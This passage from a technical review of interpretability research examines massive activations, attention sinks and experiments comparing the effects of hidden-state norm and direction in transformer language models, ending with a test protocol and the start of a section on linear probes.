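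The regularity of the spikes also suggests that a late block can cancel them by adding a learned constant of the opposite sign. The block can't measure a spike's length from its normalised input, but it doesn't need to if the spike has almost the same size in every text.

### Why the first token sets it off

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it puts a weight of 1 on itself in every attention head. Its attention output is therefore always a fixed matrix times its own normalised state, whereas a later token's output is a mixture that depends on the context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed matrix pushes first tokens towards t. That would explain why at least 98 per cent of vocabulary items spike at position 0 but rarely do so elsewhere. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings have hardly changed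 from their starting values.

The argument also requires the inputs to share a component, because a fixed matrix sends different inputs to different outputs unless it strongly amplifies that component. The exceptions suggest that training gives nearly all embeddings such a component.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same state by behaving like the first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned gains in RMSNorm, so their normalised vectors are longer than usual. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves. Little is mixed in from the context, so the same fixed matrix turns them towards t.

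### From a spike to a sink

Suppose the hidden states of two unrelated tokens have spikes of 2,000 and 1,000 in the same two coordinates, and the other 4,094 coordinates are random with a typical size of 0.5. In each state, the spikes have a combined length of 2,236, and the other coordinates have a combined length of about 32. After RMSNorm (leaving out the gains), the two spiking coordinates are about 57 and 29, and the others have a typical size of 0.014. The cosine between the two states is 0.9998, although it would be about 0 without the spikes.

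Real spiking tokens behave the same way. In LLaMA2-7B, their directions differed before the block that writes the spikes, but the cosines between them were close to 1 after it. The direction of such a state therefore carries almost no information about which token it belongs to. Doubling both spikes would barely change the normalised vector, so once the spikes are large enough, further growth has little effect on attention.

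An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The key is a linear function of the normalised state. A spiking state is almost zero outside a few coordinates, so its key combines only a few rows of the key matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys usually span one or two dimensions. The key is also nearly the same in every text, so a head can learn queries that match it. If 1,000 other tokens have equal scores and the sink's score is 7 higher, the sink receives e⁷/(e⁷ + 1,000), or about 52 per cent, of the attention. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, and no sink forms.

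The head then averages the tokens' value vectors using these weights. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) reports, as earlier work did, that sink tokens had unusually small value vectors. Attention that goes to a sink therefore adds little to the current token.

The order of these changes across layers fits this path. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared the layer where the first token's largest coordinate jumps with the layer where attention to that token jumps. The coordinate jumped two layers before attention did in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

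### One layer, one channel or one direction

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (May 2026) also traces spikes to an early feed-forward block but places more emphasis on the normalisation before it. In Qwen3-4B, the spike emerges at layer 7, where the first token's state lies largely along coordinates to which RMSNorm applies large gains. Its normalised copy is therefore much longer than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block amplifies it further. RMSNorm brings every state to the same length before applying the gains, so the normalised copies differ in length because the original states differ in direction.

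The claim that a single layer causes massive activations looks too strong. With the feed-forward block removed from that layer, the first token still developed large activations in the middle layers, though they faded later. Removing the normalisation step instead left smaller spikes that persisted. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found two blocks that produce spikes in Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues narrow the cause of massive activations to a single coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block that writes them. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of this input had a value of 8.8 for the first token of one random sequence, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. They then fed the block random vectors from a heavy-tailed distribution. Placing the largest value in coordinate 894 produced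 massive activations, but placing it in coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They identified such a coordinate in each of six models.

They also tested Sun, Canziani and colleagues' assumption that SiLU acts almost as the identity for spiking tokens. If it holds, both measures below should be close to 1.

| Model | Cosine between SiLU's input and output | Length of output relative to input |
|---|---|---|
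| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately satisfies the assumption. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out their derivation for that model and warned that the details differ in others. The assumption's failure in other models also weakens the case for the quadratic amplifier less than it seems to. Mao and colleagues prove that when one input coordinate has a large value x, the block's output grows as x², because SiLU passes large positive inputs and suppresses large negative ones. The cosine over all hidden units can be low because SiLU suppresses many of them, even if SiLU is close to the identity on the few units that produce the spike.

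The two accounts disagree about sign. A pure quadratic gives the same output for h̃ and −h̃, but Mao and colleagues found that the gating coordinate must be large and positive in three of the models and large and negative in the other three, as SiLU's asymmetry predicts.

Their test on attention suggests that coordinate 894 is not the whole cause. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, they overwrote this coordinate of the first token and measured the token's average share of attention in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. Setting the coordinate to zero, which is well within the range of ordinary tokens, therefore left the sink intact. Either other coordinates can also set off the spike, or the sink in that layer does not depend on the spike. A trigger direction mostly, but not entirely, along coordinate 894 would fit both this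 result and the random-input result.

### Whether sinks need spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time to find out which ones matter. They report the largest activation and the sink ratio, the share of attention heads that have a sink. They count a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 per cent of the head's attention on average.

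| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich norm | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich norm, query-key variant | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Conditional gate per coordinate | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Conditional gate per head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One conditional gate per token | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |

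Sandwich norm also normalises each block's output, which limits how much a block can add at once. The query-key variant applies input normalisation only to the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate. With each of these changes, spikes shrink by a factor of 7 or more, but sinks remain common and the models predict as well as before.

DynamicTanh gives the strongest evidence that sinks can form without spikes. It treats each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate can't shrink the others and produce the sparse, fixed vector that would otherwise lead to a sink. The first token still became a sink by some other means. The sandwich norm result is less clear because the largest activation is measured in absolute terms, which depend on the model's overall scale. If sandwich norm also shrinks the ordinary coordinates, a value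 of 520 could still dominate the token's state.

Spikes also form without the SwiGLU amplifier. When a single linear layer replaced each feed-forward block, the largest activation was 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9 per cent. When extra attention blocks were used instead, the figures were 637 and 73.9 per cent. In these models the spike built up gradually over several layers, so what SwiGLU adds is the ability to produce it in one step.

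Head dimension had a large effect on sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut it from 128 to 8, the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 4.1 per cent. Lost capacity could explain part of this drop, but the effect remained when they held the total size of all heads fixed. The ratio was 11.0 per cent with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52.1 per cent with 16 heads of dimension 256. This supports the geometric part of their account, in which a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys.

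Large spikes also do not guarantee many sinks. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8 per cent. Doubling the training text reduced the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3 per cent.

### Why training produces spikes

Normalisation hides the norm from the next block, so a model gains little in the forward computation from making an already large spike larger. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the gradients that training sends backwards. If a_t is the attention that token t pays to the first token, and g_t is the gradient at token t's head output, then the gradient at the first token's value vector is

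Σ_t a_t · g_t

A sink therefore collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. If 1,000 tokens each give it half their attention, the sum is 500 times as large as a typical g_t when the gradients all point the same way, and about 16 times as large when their directions are unrelated. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens, both in models they trained and in released Qwen, Llama and GLM models.

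Because RMSNorm passes smaller gradients back to longer states, a longer state at the first token weakens this concentrated gradient before it reaches earlier layers. On this account, sinks form first in training and spikes develop in response.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where the model learns C. The factor is small for short value vectors, such as those of sinks, and it also weakens their gradients. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the other tokens' average to 5.6 times. The token's norm also fell clearly, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a model with 1 billion parameters.

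V-scale also changes the forward computation, so they trained another 300-million-parameter model in which they modified only the gradients. This model again had smaller spikes and kept substantial sinks. This result is the best evidence that gradients cause spikes, though it comes from one small model.

The gradient account describes why training leads to weights that produce spikes, and the amplifier account describes how the trained weights produce them, so the two are compatible. In a trained model, a spike can produce a sink even if sinks caused spikes to develop during training.

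Chen and colleagues' argument implies a norm large enough to control the gradient but gives no upper limit. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay sets the limit. When they continued training from near the peak, the median activation kept rising without weight decay and fell with it. The peak size of a massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak.

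They also found that the random seed determines which coordinates spike. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed shared none of their three largest coordinates at the sink. In one version, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The raw gradients were far too weak to maintain these coordinates against weight decay, but Adam, which enlarges small, persistent gradients, made them strong enough. This adds to the evidence that Adam helps concentrate outliers on a few axes.

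### Deleting spikes from a trained model

Models can work well when trained without spikes, but removing spikes from a model that already has them usually stops it from working well. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this in LLaMA2-7B by zeroing four massive activations. Li extended the test to attention by clamping the three most extreme coordinates at every layer to zero or to the layer's median.

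| Model | Attention to first token before | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |

In Llama-3-8B, the attention that moved away from the first token spread widely over other tokens. Each token's share of attention to itself or to the previous token hardly changed, so the spikes supported the sink specifically. Prediction collapsed in all three models, with the loss rising from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while clamping random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. The sink survived in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the damage in those models must have another cause.

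Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. That is possible, but Llama-3-8B is also much larger and encodes positions differently. The test also used only eight sequences, and it clamped only three coordinates, so other coordinates may have sustained the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports experiments on Qwen3-4B which show that a model can relearn much of what it loses. After the layer where the spike emerges, the researchers masked coordinates of the first token's state as it entered attention. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations reduced a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 80 to 49 per cent on PIQA and from 87 to 29 per cent on ARC-Challenge. Both results are close to guessing, since PIQA questions have two answer options and most ARC-Challenge questions have four. Random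 masks also seriously reduced accuracy, so the damage is not entirely specific to the spikes. Masking coordinates with large RMSNorm gains weakened the sink, but average accuracy on five tests rose slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9 per cent.

Masking the whole state in the finished model reduced average accuracy to 37.9 per cent, but accuracy reached 62.2 per cent when the model was fine-tuned with the mask in place. The masked state is all zeros, so its key and value are also zero and attention to it adds nothing to the output. The fine-tuned model may still have sent its spare attention to the first token.

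### What sinks are for

The most common explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add for the current token must still attend to something, and attending to a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output. The gating results support this view. A conditional gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current state, so the model can switch the head off. Such gates almost eliminated sinks, whether applied per coordinate or per head. Gates that did not depend on the input left the sink ratio above 40 per cent, and gates that depended only on the token's embedding left it at 31.1 per cent. Sinks therefore seem to be a way for the model to switch heads off depending on context.

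Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, propose that gates also suppress the pattern that a sink creates across token positions. In a gated model with about 1 billion parameters, the gates removed about 95 per cent of the squared length of the head outputs, and almost the same share along sink-related patterns as along others. A difference appeared only after Kim and colleagues standardised each coordinate, when sink-related patterns kept 74 per cent of their variance and the others kept 94.5 per cent. This selective effect is real but modest, and they measured it in a model trained with gates from the start.

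Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and that sending the remaining attention to the first token helps them do this by reducing the influence of distant text. When they trained a model with the loss computed only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 per cent. But they measured sinks in the first 64 tokens, where this model had never been trained to predict anything, so it may still have had sinks at later positions. That would also explain why its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the gradient account if the model had few sinks.

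Barbero and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that sinks prevent over-mixing. As McClendon and colleagues summarise the argument, tokens' states would become too alike if every layer mixed information freely between them, especially in long texts, and attention to the first token limits this. Li provides related evidence by measuring how far a head's attention pattern, applied repeatedly, could amplify differences between tokens before they fade. Between 86 and 99.7 per cent of heads, depending on the model, scored lower than shuffled versions of the same patterns. Clamping the spikes in Llama-3-8B raised the typical score from 1.4 to 7.4, about the shuffled level. However, these results partly follow from the definition of a sink, because if all tokens attend only to the first one, the pattern gives them identical outputs and leaves no differences to amplify. The measure also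 ignores value vectors and the residual stream, which keep the tokens' states distinct in a real model.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026) connect attention sinks with compression valleys, a pattern in many models where the states of a text vary along very few directions in the middle layers. According to the summary of their theory in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, massive activations cause both the valleys and the sinks, and a model works in three phases, first mixing information, then compressing it and finally refining it.

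The link between spikes and the valley is partly arithmetic. Delisle and Tan's measurements imply that most of the apparent compression at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B came from the first token. Whether the other tokens' states are also compressed is a separate question.

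## Testing whether the model uses norm or direction

Massive activations show that a few very long states can reshape attention, but they do not show whether predictions depend on the length of an ordinary state. A natural test is to change the norm and the direction separately and compare the harm, but it is difficult to make the two changes equally large. If a state has norm 20, rotating it by 45 degrees moves it a distance of 15.3, while lengthening it by 10 per cent moves it only 2. If the rotation does more harm, that may be only because it moved the state further.

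### Matching the distance

Vardhan and Teja remove this problem by choosing a distance δ first and then finding the rescaling and the rotation that both move the state exactly that far. Multiplying h by α moves it by

‖h − αh‖ = |1 − α|·r

To rotate h by an angle θ without changing its norm, they pick a random unit vector v at right angles to u and replace h with r(cos θ·u + sin θ·v). The squared distance moved is

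r²[(1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ] = 2r²(1 − cos θ)

Setting both distances equal to δ gives

α = 1 ± δ/r and cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2r²)

For a state of norm 20 and a displacement of 5, the rescaling multiplies the state by 0.75 or 1.25. The rotation that produces the same displacement is 14.4 degrees, since the angle's cosine is 1 − 25/800 = 0.969.

A rotation and a rescaling that move the state the same distance can still affect the model differently. In a pre-norm model, a rotation changes the normalized input to the next block, whereas a rescaling affects the output only by making later updates larger or smaller relative to the state.

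### Results in Pythia

Vardhan and Teja's main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of width 1,024 and uses LayerNorm. States in its middle layers typically have a norm of 15 to 25. Vardhan and Teja perturbed every token at each of layers 8 to 15, choosing at random whether to lengthen or shorten the state when rescaling it. They measured prediction loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and accuracy on 200 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a grammar test. In each pair, only one sentence has a verb that agrees with its subject ("The dogs run", not "The dogs runs"). The model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The table shows averages over five random seeds. Without perturbation, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy 89.5 per cent.

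| Displacement | Rise in loss, rescaled | Rise in loss, rotated | Ratio | Agreement, rescaled | Agreement, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

Rotation raised the loss far more than rescaling did, but rescaling hurt agreement more. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered agreement accuracy by 20.4 points, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Vardhan and Teja call this a double dissociation, a term neuropsychologists use when two kinds of injury each impair a different ability.

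The ratio of 42.9 comes from the smallest displacement tested. The ratio falls at larger displacements, partly because the loss after rotation has little room left to rise. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 items, so assigning them equal probability would give a loss of about 10.8, and a rotation of displacement 10 already raises the loss to 11.2. The contrast in agreement is more robust because it holds when the losses are similar. Rescaling by 10 raised the loss slightly less than rotating by 5 did, yet accuracy was 56.0 per cent after rescaling and 87.9 per cent after rotation.

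In Pythia-1.4B, the loss ratios were higher, at 56.8 for a displacement of 2, 24.4 for 5 and 6.0 for 10. Vardhan and Teja suggest that larger models may rely more on direction. But a fixed displacement is a smaller fraction of a state with a larger norm, and small fractions give high ratios, so comparing the two models requires knowing the norms of their states.

Rotation and rescaling move the states equally far only at the moment of the perturbation. With a displacement of 5 at each perturbed layer, rotated states in Pythia-410M were 35.9 from their original positions by layer 15 and 123.8 by the last layer, while rescaled states were 12.7 and 38.9 away. Eight steps of length 5 in unrelated directions add up to a distance of about 14, so within the perturbed layers the network amplified the rotations but hardly amplified the rescalings.

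Repetition also makes the rescaling more disruptive. Each step changes the norm by 5 regardless of the current norm, so four shortenings would take a state of norm 20 to zero. If the blocks in between added nothing, 18 per cent of random eight-step sequences would reach zero at some point. Real updates make this less likely, but a state that has become very short loses most of what earlier layers wrote, because the next updates outweigh it. If the norm falls below the displacement, shortening makes α negative and reverses the direction. At a displacement of 20, a single step can do this. For example, a state of norm 15 would have α = −0.33. The rescaling results at large displacements may therefore reflect substantial damage to direction.

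### Repairing the damage

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja ran the model once without perturbation and saved some of its internal results. They then perturbed the states, put the saved results back, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.

| Restored at displacement 5 | Rotation damage recovered | Rescaling damage recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
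| LayerNorm outputs, layers 8–15 | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They suggest that direction works mainly through attention, by determining which tokens attend to which, while magnitude works partly through LayerNorm. The attention result held in Pythia-1.4B, where the figures were 23.8 and 2.0 per cent. However, rotation made attention more diffuse in the smaller model and slightly more concentrated in the larger one.

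The two repairs overlap, though. Attention takes normalised states as its only input, so restoring all the LayerNorm outputs in a layer also restores its attention and feed-forward outputs. The LayerNorm repair should therefore undo at least as much rotation damage as the attention repair, but it undid less than half as much. This may be because feed-forward blocks partly correct a rotated state, and restoring their original outputs prevents this correction.

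Vardhan and Teja suggest that roughly 70 per cent of the damage, which neither repair explains, passes through feed-forward blocks and the residual stream. The residual stream is the likelier route, because the LayerNorm repair already gives the feed-forward blocks in layers 8 to 15 their original inputs. Most of the damage must then be in the displaced state that layer 15 passes on.

### What is encoded and what is used

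A probe can show that a state contains some information, but only an intervention can show that the model relies on it. Vardhan and Teja use this distinction to explain why rescaling states harmed agreement more than changing their direction did, even though direction carried nearly all the syntactic information they tested for. They trained linear probes to tell six parts of speech apart, where guessing gives 16.7 per cent accuracy. The probes reached 82.3 per cent on whole states, 81.6 on directions alone and 29.7 on norms alone. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction encodes what kind of word a token is, while magnitude affects how the model uses that information.

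Their layer-by-layer figures are less clear-cut, with accuracy over seven layers averaging 91.6 per cent for whole states and 79.9 per cent for directions, a gap of almost 12 points compared with less than one. The norm alone does not account for this gap, since accuracy using the norm alone was only about 19 per cent at layers 8 to 20.

One possible reason magnitude matters to syntax is parse depth, the number of steps between a word and the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. Deeper words had slightly longer state vectors (r = 0.142). The large sample makes this correlation clearly statistically significant, but it accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance in depth. Rescaling the vectors reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotating them left it at 0.126.

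This is poor evidence that the model uses the norm to keep track of depth. Randomly changing the norms weakens any correlation with them, whether or not the model depends on it, and a rotation leaves the norms unchanged by design. No block reads the norm directly, and the direction also contains plenty of information about the tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that probes in a pre-norm model recovered 77.6 per cent of the links between words from raw states and 77.4 per cent from layer-normalised ones.

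The distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses applies to directions as well as norms. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two probe directions for the same pair of classes in Qwen3-1.7B, one fitted before the final normalisation and one after it. Their accuracies were 88.9 and 89.4 per cent, but the cosine between them was only 0.49, and the first had about half the causal effect of the second. Accuracy alone would not have shown which direction was better for changing the model's behaviour.

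### Whether sentence pairs hide the damage

A rotation of displacement 5 raised Pythia-410M's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences from about 61 to 2,600, yet the model still chose the grammatical sentence in 87.9 per cent of pairs. This is possible because the test only compares the log-probabilities of the two sentences. If the grammatical sentence scores −30 and the ungrammatical one −32, a perturbation that lowers both by 20 gives −50 and −52, and the answer is still right. A perturbation that lowers the grammatical sentence's score by 7 and the other's by 4 gives −37 and −36, and the answer is wrong, although the total reduction is much smaller.

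Agreement accuracy thus measures how unequally the damage falls on two nearly identical sentences, while the loss measures total damage. Rotation quite likely harmed both sentences of most pairs about equally. High accuracy after rotation therefore shows only that enough of the difference between the two sentences survived, not that the model's handling of syntax was intact.

This explains how accuracy can survive a rotation, but not why it fell after rescaling. Vardhan and Teja's explanation, that syntax depends on magnitude, is one candidate. Two others come from the design of the experiment:

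- Shortening may have erased information that agreement needs, such as whether the subject is plural, by letting later updates outweigh it.
- The random choice between lengthening and shortening may have treated the two sentences differently. Random rotations by the same angle tend to do similar harm because their effects are spread over a thousand dimensions. A run of shortenings and a run of lengthenings can have very different effects, so one sentence may lose more probability than the other for reasons unrelated to grammar.

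An experimenter could distinguish erasure from unequal treatment by giving both sentences the same random choices and recording the gap between their log-probabilities, not just its sign. Erasure would shrink the average gap towards zero. Unequal treatment would mainly widen the spread of the gaps, and its effect should disappear once the choices are the same.

### The reversal in TinyLlama

Vardhan and Teja found that their results carried over poorly to other model families. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation raised the loss 32.7 times as much as rescaling at a displacement of 2, but restoring attention recovered more of the rescaling damage (34.4 per cent) than of the rotation damage (27.0 per cent). An instruction-tuned version of OPT behaved like the original. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, even the main result reversed, and rescaling raised the loss about five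 times as much as rotation at small displacements.

They conclude that the dissociation occurs only in certain architectures, and that the type of normalisation probably causes the reversal. A weakness of this explanation is that RMSNorm and LayerNorm both discard the overall scale of a state.

Differences in scale between models could produce the reversal even if the models use norms in the same way. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports average norms of about 6 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B and about 400 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. A displacement of 2 would be a third of the norm in the first case and half a per cent in the second. If TinyLlama's states are as short as Mistral's, a few shortenings in a row would nearly erase them. If they are shorter than the displacement, a single shortening would make them point the opposite way. For example, the "rescaling" would turn a state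 of norm 1.5 by 180 degrees, while the matching rotation would turn it by only 84. Repeating the test with displacements set as a fraction of each state's norm would show whether scale is the cause.

### Swapping norms and directions between tokens

Naihin and Stambler ran a different test while arguing for sparse autoencoders that score features mostly by direction. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts in Qwen3-8B and swapped either the directions or the norms of the two tokens' states. If the states are r₁u₁ and r₂u₂, where r is the norm and u is the direction, swapping directions turns the first into r₁u₂, and swapping norms turns it into r₂u₁. They measured the effect of each swap by the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after it.

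Swapping directions changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms. Across three layers, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 and grew with depth. This growth is expected, because a change in norm acts only through later updates, and few of these remain near the end of the network. A very high ratio at a late layer therefore reflects the layer's depth more than the model's reliance on direction.

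The two swaps also move the state by different distances. Two unrelated directions are about 90 degrees apart, so swapping them moves a state by about 1.41 times its norm. If norms vary by 10 per cent, which is typical of ordinary tokens in Qwen models, the average squared distance for a direction swap is 100 times that for a norm swap. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small displacement, so distance alone could produce a ratio of around 100. This rule is less reliable for a change as large as 90 degrees, but it shows that most of the measured ratio of 219 might be due to the size of the changes.

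Another of Naihin and Stambler's tests supports this reading. They replaced a token's direction with a random one and compared the effect with that of multiplying its norm by 0.5 to 5, which moves the state by up to four times its length. The new direction still had more effect, but only by a factor of 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27. By contrast, norm mattered more in TinyLlama, another RMSNorm model.

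### Further evidence from RMSNorm models

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* makes a similar comparison in ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, all of which use RMSNorm. It intervenes on the large part of the state that has little direct effect on the next token. One intervention shuffles this part's coordinates and flips their signs at random, which keeps its norm but destroys its direction. The other halves its norm. At an early layer, the shuffle produced a KL divergence of 2.846, compared with 0.047 for halving. On a set of 84 prompts, 6.1 per cent of outputs stayed the same after the shuffle and 38.8 per cent after halving. Halving left more outputs unchanged than the shuffle did in all ten models.

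These distances also differ. The shuffle moves the component by about 1.41 times its length and halving moves it by 0.5 times, so the squared distances differ by a factor of 8. The KL divergences differ by much more, a factor of 60, so direction probably does matter more here. But halving still changed more than 60 per cent of the outputs, so the component's length had some effect. Halving is also not a pure test of the norm, because shrinking one part of a state turns the whole state towards the other parts.

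The best evidence from meaningful directions comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas's *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Before the answer began, they turned the last prompt token's hidden state at one late layer towards a direction they had built for that question. To build it, they took hidden states from the model's written-out reasoning and checked which ones led to the correct answer when transplanted.

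| Change to one late state | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turned a quarter of the way to the target | 54% | 56% |
| Turned half of the way | 71% | 67% |
| Turned all the way | 85% | 86% |
| Target inserted at a quarter of its length | 70% | 60% |
| Target inserted at half its length | 83% | 83% |
| Target inserted at four times its length | 84% | 86% |

Varying the norm over an eightfold range barely changed accuracy, while varying the angle changed it by about 30 points. Accuracy fell only when the inserted state had a very small norm, as expected if later updates then outweighed it. Finding the directions requires the correct answers, so these accuracies do not measure what the models could do unaided, but this does not invalidate the comparison between norm and angle. The comparison is limited because the state was inserted at a late layer, leaving few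 blocks through which a change in norm could act.

### Why the studies disagree

Direction matters more than norm in most of the tests, but the ratios range from about 2 to more than 2,000, and norm matters more in TinyLlama. The tests' designs differ in several ways that could explain these differences in results.

| Test | Where | Change of direction | Change of norm | Distances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
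| Vardhan and Teja | All tokens, eight layers | Random rotation | Up or down by δ | Yes |
| Naihin and Stambler, swap | One token, one layer | Another token's direction | Another token's norm | No |
| Naihin and Stambler, scaling | One token, one layer | Random direction | 0.5 to 5 times | No |
| *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* | Part of the state, one early layer | Shuffled coordinates | Halved | No |
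| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Last prompt token, one late layer | Towards a useful direction | 0.25 to 4 times | No |

Vardhan and Teja's experiment perturbs every token at eight layers, so the perturbation can accumulate and the model can't recover information from unaffected positions. The experiment therefore measures how well the model tolerates a general disturbance, whereas the single-token tests measure what one state contributes. Because of this difference, the ratios from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

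The choice of direction also matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates states at constant norm towards six kinds of direction, including random ones, SAE features and principal components. It finds that models tolerate small rotations but are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that later layers pull natural states back towards certain regions but respond differently to synthetic states with similar statistics. A random rotation may therefore do less harm than a rotation towards a meaningful direction if the network can correct it, or more harm if it produces a state the network never encounters.

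*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that moving from one real state towards another adds the second state and also subtracts part of the first. These moves changed the output more than moves along mixtures of real states that excluded the original. A fair rotation towards a real state should use only the part of that state at right angles to the original.

Sink tokens distort the two main tests in opposite ways, and neither Vardhan and Teja nor Naihin and Stambler report excluding them. A displacement of 5 turns a sink of norm 1,000 by only 0.3 degrees or changes its norm by only half a per cent, so the matched test barely changes it. A direction swap can destroy the sink, while a norm swap leaves its direction intact. If a few of the 500 pairs included sinks, they could have raised the average effect of swapping directions considerably.

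The type of normalisation does not explain the disagreement well. Vardhan and Teja found direction more important in LayerNorm models and norm more important in their one RMSNorm model. Naihin and Stambler found almost the reverse when they tested whether cosine or projection better predicted the effect of removing a feature. Cosine was the better predictor at deep layers of most RMSNorm models but lost its advantage at deep layers of LayerNorm models. On present evidence, direction matters more than norm for a model's immediate predictions in most models tested, while the special link between norm and syntax remains unproven.

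### A test protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems and needs only access to a model's states.

1. Record the norm of every token's state at an early, a middle and a late layer. Set aside tokens with norms more than 10 times the median, and test them separately.
2. Choose displacements as fractions of each state's own norm, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. For a fraction f, multiply the state by 1 − f or 1 + f, and rotate it by 2·arcsin(f/2). The angles for these four fractions are 2.9, 5.7, 14.4 and 29.0 degrees. In a LayerNorm model, subtract the mean of the coordinates first, apply the change, and add the mean back.
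3. Perturb one token at one layer before trying all tokens or several layers. Report lengthening and shortening separately, because they can have different effects.
4. Rotate towards random directions and also towards real states from the same position in other texts, using only the part at right angles to the original state.
5. Measure KL divergence and loss on ordinary text. For sentence pairs, use the same random choices in both sentences and report the average gap in log-probability and its spread, as well as accuracy.
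6. Check the code by rescaling the state just before the final normalisation. The predictions should not change. Then rescale an earlier state together with all later updates at that position, which should also leave the predictions unchanged.
7. Plot the damage from rotation and rescaling against the displacement at each layer, instead of reporting a single ratio. If rescaling by 0.5 or 1.5 changes little at the layer of interest, a tool that ignores the norm is unlikely to miss much that affects the model's output from there on. If it changes a lot, repeat the test on the behaviour that the tool is meant to detect, because average loss can hide damage to a particular ability.

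## Training a linear probe when norms vary

A linear probe reduces a state to one weighted sum, so norm and direction reach its score together. With learned weights w and an offset b, the score for a state h of norm r is

w·h + b = r·‖w‖·cos(w, h) + b

The cosine measures how well the state matches the probe's direction. The norm multiplies that match, whether or not the norm is related to the property the probe should detect.

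### How a long state outscores a better match

Suppose a model has width 4,096, and a probe has weights of length 1 and an offset of −4. A positive score means the property is present.

| Token | Norm | Cosine with w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
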